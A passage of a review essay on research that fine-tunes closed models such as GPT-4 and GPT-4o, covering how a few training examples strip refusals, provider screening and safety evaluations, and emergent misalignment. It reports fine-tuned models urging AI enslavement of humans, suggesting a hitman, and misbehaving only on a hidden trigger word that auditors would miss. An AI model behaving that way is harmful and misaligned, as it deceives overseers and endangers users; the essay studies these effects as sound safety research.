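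With only 59 requests, the uncertainty range for the second figure is roughly 86% to 98%, still far above 6.8%. A more serious limitation is that the test requests came from the same sources as the training examples. When Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 requests that were more complex, the fine-tuned model answered 10 directly and refused 6. Fine-tuning had therefore also changed how the model responded to requests unlike those in the training file, though less completely.

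The model kept most of its abilities on the benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 scored 82.0% before fine-tuning and 81.3% after, compared with 69.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest drop on the five benchmarks was three percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for preparing the data. They had to guess the price of training because OpenAI had not yet set one for GPT-4.

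Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests and used GPT-4 as the judge, on the same scale as Qi and colleagues. Their results depend heavily on the training data:

| Training data | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 rate | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 0.8% | 4.33 | 63.7% |
| 10 harmful examples | rejected by OpenAI | rejected by OpenAI | 4.84 | 89.6% |
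| 1,000 examples from Alpaca | 1.13 | 1.3% | 4.75 | 87.1% |
| The harmless data with the largest effect on GPT-4 | 4.60 | 80.8% | 4.83 | 90.0% |

OpenAI's screening blocked the explicitly harmful datasets for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. The Alpaca dataset, which had noticeably weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' test, barely affected GPT-4's. But other data without harmful content raised GPT-4's rate of harmful responses from near zero to 80.8%. All three groups found that data could pass OpenAI's screening and still weaken a model's refusals.

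These rates depend heavily on the test, as the GPT-3.5 column shows. Untuned GPT-3.5 had a harmfulness rate of 63.7%, compared with 1.8% in the earlier study, presumably because Pelrine and colleagues worded their requests to encourage compliance. The GPT-4 model with a rate of 80.8% dropped to 3.5% when they made the same requests plainly. Testing it only with plain requests would have suggested that its safety training was almost intact.

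A low score can also mean that a model has become less useful, because failing to answer a request properly can produce the same score as refusing it. One harmless dataset reduced GPT-3.5's rate from 63.7% to 54.8%. The same data raised GPT-4's rate to 34.4%, but on most of the remaining requests it repeated the question or wrote something evasive. Pelrine and colleagues concluded that this training had weakened GPT-4's helpfulness as well as its safeguards.

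### When ordinary data weakens refusals

Later work narrowed the finding about ordinary data but did not settle it. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, distinguished open-ended instructions, such as those in Alpaca and Dolly, from tasks with a known right answer, such as multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical reasoning. The model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 0.19%, about one reply in 520, while its accuracy on the task rose from 83.6% to 86.9%. Llama 2 7B's attack success rate on the same requests stayed at 0% after training on each of seven such datasets, including school mathematics problems.

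Eiras and colleagues' conclusion that customers with this kind of data are unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident seems too general. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, the same collection of mathematics problems, substantially weakened safety in two newer open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. The studies used different models, training methods and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. Even so, the newer result shows that training only on examples with correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

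The type of data matters in another way. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked whether the content of the data causes the damage or whether any round of fine-tuning would do the same. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly itself, then trained it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose far less than when they trained it on the original answers. The procedure was identical in both cases, so most of the damage must have come from what was new in the data. (They describe their two open-weight models as instruction-tuned, but the names they give, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, appear to be those of base models. If so, some of the rise may reflect models learning to follow instructions at all.)

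They also trained each model five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. At a temperature above 0, one fine-tuned model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and complied on another. This variation is too small to explain the jumps in the 2023 studies, but a small difference between two fine-tuned models may be due to chance, and researchers would have to repeat the training to find out.

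### What a provider does before and after training

A provider with a fine-tuning API can check the customer's data before training and the model afterwards. Microsoft documents both checks for fine-tuning on its Azure cloud. Azure scans the training file. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Azure tells the customer which categories were involved, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it.

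OpenAI has similar safeguards and, according to its *Safety checks*, runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. In a job log that Fraser and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI spent 13 minutes evaluating a fine-tuned model against its usage policies before enabling it. The evaluation appears as "refusals_v3" in customers' logs, and users in the forum thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* list some of its categories, including hate and sexual content.

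These precautions are sensible for a company that sells a product, but they make the product much harder to use for research. Researchers want to know how training changes a model, but they can observe only the combined effect of training and safeguards.

Screening of fine-tuning files leaves gaps in the data. Pelrine and colleagues couldn't compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on harmful examples because OpenAI rejected the files for one of the models. A rejection shows how the screening treated that file, not how robust the model is, so the empty cells in their table aren't evidence that GPT-4 resisted the training.

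If a provider tests fine-tuned models before releasing them, it can distort a researcher's estimate of their average harmfulness. Suppose five training runs on the same data produce models with harmfulness rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, and the provider releases only those below 20%. The researcher measures an average of 10%, although the average across all five models is 20%. The researcher can report how many jobs failed, but can't measure the withheld models.

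A provider could also intervene during training by adding its own examples of refusals to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. When they trained on the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples gave a rate of 19.7% instead of 31.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. In each case the model was still less safe than the original.

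Eiras and colleagues found that safety examples worked better when rewritten in the style of the customer's data. They altered PIQA in several ways to see how much harm a malicious customer could do, and the most harmful version raised GPT-3.5's attack success rate to 56.0%. Adding standard safety examples at a rate of 10% reduced this to 23.9%, while the rewritten examples reduced it to 0%. The model was also slightly more accurate on the task with the rewritten examples than without them.

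That result helps providers but complicates outside research. If OpenAI quietly added such examples, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model's original safety training had lasted or the provider had renewed it. Eiras and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 2 for this reason. They add that, because they had no knowledge of OpenAI's internal process, later studies of GPT-3.5 might not reproduce their results.

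### The GPT-4o-mini result

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight models on Alpaca and Dolly, then tested them with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A Mistral model trained on human-labelled replies judged the responses. In every experiment with the original datasets, the two open-weight models became more harmful. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful on average, although its results varied widely between training runs.

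The simplest reading is that OpenAI had fixed the weakness that Qi and colleagues found, which may be all that matters to a customer. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini's own safety training is more durable than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A final evaluation that only approves or rejects models can't make them safer, and Fraser and colleagues mention no rejected jobs, so something else probably lowered the scores. OpenAI could have added safety data or filtered the replies, or GPT-4o-mini itself might respond differently to these datasets. Fraser and colleagues suspected extra moderation during training or use, and wrote that they could say little about the direct effect of fine-tuning on safety.

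The fine-tuning interface gave the researchers few ways to investigate. They could choose the number of passes through the training data, the random seed and a batch size of up to 32, but OpenAI didn't disclose the training method. OpenAI saved versions of the model from only the last three of the five passes, so the researchers couldn't test it after the first or second pass, and most of the change might have happened by then.

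Partway through the experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that their account had generated text for political campaigning, which its terms forbid. The benchmark's ten questions on promoting political beliefs almost certainly triggered the warning. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions from the remaining tests. Studying refusals requires sending requests that the provider prohibits, and the provider of a closed model can object.

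Cost also limited the researchers. One training run cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so they repeated training with different seeds only on Alpaca. These sums are small for an institution, but they add up when a reliable estimate needs several runs for each dataset and model.

Finally, some replies were bad even though the average was low. GPT-4o-mini refused most requests, but when a fine-tuned version complied with a request for hateful text, the reply was sometimes far more abusive than anything the original had written. One version produced a death threat against voters. Counting only refusals would not have shown how abusive the replies were.

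### Safeguards that change between experiments

A provider can update its safeguards at any time. Before publishing, Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which began filtering some harmful inputs. Their training data still passed the filters when they wrote their paper in November 2023, but by December, Pelrine and colleagues found that OpenAI's screening blocked it. The change fixed a vulnerability but prevented anyone outside OpenAI from repeating the original experiment. Qi and colleagues had anticipated this loss of reproducibility and judged it acceptable in exchange for safer models.

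Customers with no interest in safety research have had similar experiences. In an October 2025 forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer reports that a model trained from GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety evaluation, although the same dataset, seed and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reports that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it as unsafe for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. In early 2026, the evaluation itself sometimes broke down. The log in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* shows that training finished normally but the evaluation then failed three times with an internal error. Users in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* describe the same failure with quite different datasets.

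These are individual complaints that nobody has checked independently, but they fit what the published studies found. They also show why a researcher should record the date of each job as well as the model's name, since two experiments on "GPT-4.1 mini" a month apart may have gone through different safeguards.

### What closed models added

Qi and colleagues could have shown with Llama 2 alone that a few examples can undo safety training. Tests on closed models in 2023 were still worth running because they showed that a fine-tuning API could remove much of the safety advantage of keeping weights secret. Regulators might reasonably have treated a closed model as safer than one that anyone can download, since customers can't tamper with its weights directly. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded that fine-tuning services conflict with the safeguards that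 developers build into their models.

The GPT-4 results also involved a more capable model than the open-weight ones of the time. A version of GPT-4 that no longer refuses but still scores 81.3% on MMLU is a bigger concern than a small Llama model that no longer refuses. These studies were sound tests of what a paying customer could obtain from OpenAI in late 2023, since customers, like the researchers, get the model and its safeguards as one package. The further claim that the studies measured how deeply safety training had changed the model is weaker.

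For that question, open-weight models are better. Researchers can train them with no hidden safeguards, save a copy after every pass, and examine their internals for the cause. They can also test ways to restore lost safety behavior. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the direction in a model's activations that accompanies refusal and writing it back into the weights of a fine-tuned version that has lost it. Open-weight experiments can't establish whether the safety training of a particular closed model would last, because its developer may have used different methods and far more data.

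OpenAI's fine-tuning service has never included its strongest recent models, so researchers cannot use it to test whether those models' safety training lasts. The service covers only older model lines, and o4-mini is the only reasoning model it supports for reinforcement fine-tuning. The 2023 results therefore describe two older models under safeguards that no longer exist, and do not show how well refusals would survive fine-tuning in GPT-5 or its successors.

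## Fine-tuning closed models to study how training generalises

Researchers call it generalisation when a model learns something that its training examples didn't contain, as happened when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions from Alpaca weakened its refusals. From 2024, several groups used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to study generalisation itself.

They write a dataset about one narrow subject, fine-tune a model on it, and then ask the model about something else. They also train a second copy on a control dataset that differs only in the property they want to study. Because they choose the data, this is an experiment in the same sense as a drug trial:

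$$\text{effect} = \text{rate after the test data} - \text{rate after the control data}$$

If a model fine-tuned on flawed code gives harmful answers to 20% of unrelated questions, and a copy fine-tuned on correct code gives none, the flaws account for the 20-point difference. The comparison also reduces the problem of hidden safeguards. An undisclosed step that affects both copies equally doesn't change the difference between them, but a step that depends on the content of the data, such as adding refusals only to suspicious files, can still change it.

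### Facts that no single example states

A developer might delete dangerous information from a model's training data and still leave hints scattered through it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No example identified City 50337 as Paris, and a single distance fits every point on a circle around the known city.

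The researchers trained ten models, each on about 5,000 examples per city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning first. A model that knew the five cities but not their code names would have been right about 20% of the time. An ordinary GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models even with up to 200 relevant examples in its prompt, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training.

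In another task, each example showed a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance with 90% confidence, so the models had to combine many examples. They were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

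*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats these results as examples of inductive out-of-context reasoning, the ability to infer a pattern from observations spread through the training data. The ability was unreliable, and models that could write down simple functions such as $x + 14$ after seeing only inputs and outputs often failed on more complex ones. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that 2024 models could reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because that would take far more complicated reasoning.

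GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. The researchers couldn't attribute this to size, since the two models might also have differed in architecture or in how OpenAI fine-tuned them. The researchers got similar results on one task with the open-weight Llama 3.

### Whether a model can predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to test whether a model has information about itself that another model can't learn by studying its behaviour. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers asked the model what the second character of its continuation would be, in this case "u", and checked its answer by giving it the original prompt in a separate conversation.

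Without training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompt left out of the training data.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
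|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so if general ability explained the results, it should have predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions about its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

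The advantage was limited to simple questions. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 points better than another model did. Models couldn't predict properties of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama (76.5% against 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge from the user.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its likely reply internally and then work out that reply's second character. This would explain the failures on long replies, but they present it as speculation and leave it for others to test on open-weight models. If they are right, the self-knowledge they found is modest, because the model would only be running its usual computation on a quoted prompt. Song and colleagues later found no sign of privileged self-knowledge in 21 open-weight models' judgements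 about grammar, but they had not trained those models to predict themselves, so the two results are compatible.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers on many other subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They released a first version of the paper in February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026.

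Their dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every reply consisted only of code with a security vulnerability and did not warn the user. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as the researchers had expected.

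They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. One advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

GPT-4o also served as the judge, rating each answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 100. According to the article's supplement, the researchers calculated each score from this closed model's token probabilities, averaging the possible ratings weighted by the probability of each. If the judge gave a 60% probability to a rating of 20 and 40% to a rating of 40, the score would be 28. They counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned, and dropped answers that a similar judge had rated below 50 for coherence.

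The 20% is a share of the coherent answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. It doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and they warn that their tests may not predict practical harm. The comparison with 0% is more informative than the 20% alone.

Three control datasets tested simpler explanations:

| Control dataset | Explanation it tests | Result |
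|---|---|---|
| Secure code in reply to the same requests | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect | No similar misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | The model has merely lost its refusals | It complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance for teaching | Insecure code is enough by itself | No similar misalignment |

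The third control is the most revealing because it changes only the request and keeps the code the same, so the code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the difference comes from the intent the replies imply. Giving flawed code to someone who doesn't know about the flaw suggests malice, while supplying it as an example for a class doesn't. The model trained on insecure code also usually still refused openly harmful requests, which distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues had studied.

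A further experiment used training data without code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on them became misaligned too, most strongly when the test questions imitated the format of the training data. Fine-tuning on sequences that GPT-4o generated without the instruction had almost no effect.

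The models trained on code also gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in Python, including some models that had seemed unaffected. Other models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger word, so an auditor who didn't know the word would have found nothing wrong. A model that passes a behavioural test may therefore fail it if the prompt changes.

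### Which models it affects

The effect varied greatly between OpenAI's models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 20%. GPT-4.1 mini was less affected than GPT-4.1, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. Betley and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible, which fits their hypothesis, because inferring intent from code takes some skill. But these models may differ in much more than capability, and OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes.

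Open-weight models allow a better test of the effect of model size, though the results conflict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined 12 of them and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. Yet Turner, Soligo and colleagues had produced the effect in much smaller models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team got 40% misaligned answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

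Part of the difference may come from the training data. Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports instead of insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, though they attributed this to how they had generated the data. A small model that seems unaffected by one dataset could still become misaligned when trained on another.

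The two groups also disagree about whether a developer could prevent the effect by ending training early. Betley and colleagues doubted it because, when they saved a version of an open-weight Qwen model every ten steps, misalignment began to rise after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Both can be right if a developer is willing to lose some performance on the task.

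OpenAI customers are less able to stop training early, because a job that passes through the data only once yields only the final model. For such cases, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance.

Like harmfulness scores, misalignment rates depend on the test and the judge. Wang and colleagues asked 44 questions and used a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that damage to a model's general abilities can also look like misalignment. It proposes a benchmark with harmless control datasets and a separate measure of ability. The paper also compares the kinds of misbehaviour in models that have the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions.

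Researchers were still fine-tuning closed models in 2026. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests possible defences on GPT-4.1, the largest model that OpenAI's public service could fine-tune, and runs the same experiments on two open-weight models. It trains each model in two stages, with five random seeds for the first. OpenAI's service chose the training settings for GPT-4.1 automatically, while the researchers chose those for the open-weight models.

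### Traits passed on through numbers

In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, unlike the number sequences from the "evil" GPT-4o, which contained suggestive numbers such as 666. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often named the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own.

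Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API. In the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for only a few animals. Nief and colleagues found that the result depended on training details that OpenAI's customers can't see or choose.

They trained most of their students with LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

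$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust all 16.8 million. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open-weight models. The table shows how often Qwen mentioned wolves after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, compared with 8.9% before training.

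| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that mentioned a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. Without that prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its replies. By switching the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens, the researchers traced most of the effect for cats and eagles to the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which had appeared in every training example.

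This is good evidence that subliminal learning in these open-weight models is fragile and depends on LoRA. Whether the same is true of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is unknown, because OpenAI doesn't say how it fine-tunes them. An outsider could repeat the test with different system prompts through the API, but could not vary the rank, compare LoRA with full fine-tuning or switch the correction off at one word.

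### What access to the weights added

Wang and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could examine GPT-4o's internals. They first extended the behavioural experiment and found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A customer could have run this experiment through the API.

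They also used models that outsiders couldn't obtain. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so safety training was not the cause. Betley and colleagues came to the same conclusion by fine-tuning a Qwen base model. Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to produce the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model received only a score for each answer, so it could not have picked up a malicious style from example replies.

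To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations and often corresponds to a recognisable idea. They measured how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.

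A feature can rise without causing anything, so they tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Some features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers when $\alpha$ was positive and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when $\alpha$ was negative. The researchers focused on the ten features with the strongest effects. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" because the texts that activated it most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples including a war criminal and a fan-fiction villain.

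Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for why a model fine-tuned on bad advice starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In their account, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because this makes the advice more likely and so reduces the training error. The model then shows that character's other habits as well.

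The features also signalled misalignment at lower proportions of incorrect data than the model's answers did. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, and the model began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% incorrect data, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

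They acknowledge that this was an easy case for the method. They knew which behaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models that differed only by a short round of training. Their first account was incomplete. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning had also weakened other features, and that reactivating some of them made the misaligned models behave better.

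Open weights let people outside OpenAI do similar work. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They also produced it by changing a single weight matrix with rank-1 LoRA, and an effect confined to so small a change is much easier to analyse. Some of the same researchers then found a direction in a model's activations that they could remove to suppress the misbehaviour, as Betley and colleagues report.

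*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reused Turner and colleagues' 7,049 pairs of good and bad medical advice to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5. It found that misalignment was infrequent but covered a broad range of content.

| Research | Main access | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | OpenAI's fine-tuning API, with open-weight models for some tests | The phenomenon, and controls that ruled out simpler causes |
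| Wang and colleagues | The internals of GPT-4o, and unreleased versions of OpenAI's models | Features that cause or suppress it, and an earlier warning |
| Turner and colleagues | Small open-weight models | Simple, coherent examples that anyone can train and examine |

### Whether behaviour can settle the mechanism

Behavioural experiments may not distinguish between internal changes that produce the same answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers could come from a stronger malicious character, weaker helpful features, or both. Betley and colleagues' controls showed that the user's request mattered, but "perceived intent" describes the pattern in the data without identifying anything in the model that an engineer could measure or remove. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) calls for an understanding of the effect that goes beyond observing behaviour.

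The objection is right about mechanism, but it understates how much behavioural evidence can rule out. Researchers could reject two explanations without looking inside GPT-4o. The teaching control showed that insecure code alone was not enough to explain the result, and lost refusals could not explain it either because the model still refused harmful requests.

Access to the internals hasn't settled the question either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. They compared a base model's internal representations of the test questions with those of the training data. The closer a question was to the centre of the training data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would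 mean that a closer question always got more malicious answers. They also found no direction for misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another, whereas Wang and colleagues' features worked across all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o they studied.

Betley and colleagues had already seen part of this pattern in model outputs, which were misaligned more often when questions used the format of the training data. That result fits Li and colleagues' account well, but it doesn't exclude a persona that becomes more active in familiar contexts. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same models to choose between the two explanations, which only OpenAI can do for GPT-4o.

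The best argument for the behavioural work is that it found the phenomenon the others set out to explain. Wang and colleagues' method needs a fine-tuning dataset, a known change in behaviour and a set of questions that reveals the change. Betley and colleagues supplied an example of all three, including the 44 questions. Without a known effect, a search through 2.1 million features would have had no obvious starting point. OpenAI credits Betley and colleagues' work with inspiring substantial research within the interpretability community.

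Researchers could have made the discovery on open-weight models, since Betley and colleagues reproduced it in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. But the rate in that model was only a few per cent on the same eight questions, which a researcher might easily have dismissed as noise. The 20% rate in GPT-4o was much harder to overlook. Turner and colleagues found higher rates in small models, but only after the effect was already known.

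Closed models were therefore most useful for discovering the effect, and open-weight models were better for finding out how it works. An explanation from one model may not apply to another, though. Anyone with access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service could measure the 50% rate in GPT-4.1, but only OpenAI can check whether the features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o cause it.

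## How developers withdrew these features, and their reasons

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service behind most of these results. It had already restricted prompt scoring in 2023 and logit bias in 2024, and its reasoning models have rarely returned log-probabilities. The company explained only some of these changes. It also added features during this period, so access did not shrink steadily.

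The table lists the main changes. The last column rates only the evidence for the motive.

| Date | Feature | Change | Stated reason | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prompt scoring | OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for supplied text on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | None known | Weak |
| January 4, 2024 | Older completion models | OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 and its predecessors | A move to the chat API | Good |
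| Early 2024 | Logit bias with log-probabilities | Google restricted the combination | To hinder model stealing, according to Carlini and colleagues | Strong |
| March 3, 2024 | Logit bias with log-probabilities | OpenAI stopped logit bias from altering the returned log-probabilities | The same, from the same source | Strong |
| September 12, 2024 | Log-probabilities | o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, returned none | None known | Weak |
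| November 2025 to spring 2026 | Log-probabilities | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some, unreliably, with reasoning off | None known | Weak |
| May 7, 2026 | Fine-tuning | OpenAI closed it to organisations that had never used it | Newer models follow instructions and formats better | Moderate |
| July 2, 2026 | Fine-tuning | OpenAI closed it to organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model for 60 days | The same | Moderate |
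| September 3, 2026 | Log-probabilities | GPT-6 Astra returned none | None given | Weak |
| September 28, 2026 | Older completion models | Scheduled end of babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Reliability, simpler choice, declining use | Moderate |
| October 23, 2026 | Older models and their fine-tuned versions | Scheduled end of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o4-mini and others | Reliability, simpler choice | Moderate |
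| November 17, 2026 | Log-probabilities | GPT-6.2 returned none | None given | Weak |
| January 6, 2027 | Fine-tuning | Scheduled end of new jobs for all remaining customers | Newer models follow instructions and formats better | Moderate |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Scheduled end of both lines and their fine-tuned versions | None given | Weak |

### Prompt scoring and the completion models

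Prompt scoring depended on combining two options, "echo" and log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped allowing the combination in 2023, although customers could still use either option alone. Hu and Levy noticed this change to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted their paper.

Carlini and colleagues cite the change as an example of a common kind of security measure, in which a provider forbids using two features together but allows each alone. Their comparison doesn't show why OpenAI made the change. Prompt scoring also helped outsiders test whether a model had trained on copyrighted books, which OpenAI may have wanted to prevent, but this is speculation.

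OpenAI's separate decision to focus on chat would have made prompt scoring scarcer anyway, because prompt scoring needs a completion endpoint and models released only for chat lacked one. In *gpt 4 api general availability*, the company labelled its completion service "legacy" and said that it would focus on the chat service and had no plans to release new public models for completions. On January 4, 2024, it replaced the older completion models with babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The retired models included text-davinci-003, which Shi and colleagues had tested for copyrighted books and Pacchiardi and colleagues had used to train their lie detector.

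Access to the log-probabilities of a model's own replies improved in the same period. OpenAI added them to its chat service on December 15, 2023, along with a list of the most likely alternatives, according to its *Changelog*. The earlier lack of log-probabilities in that service had limited Hu and Levy's study.

### The March 2024 change to logit bias

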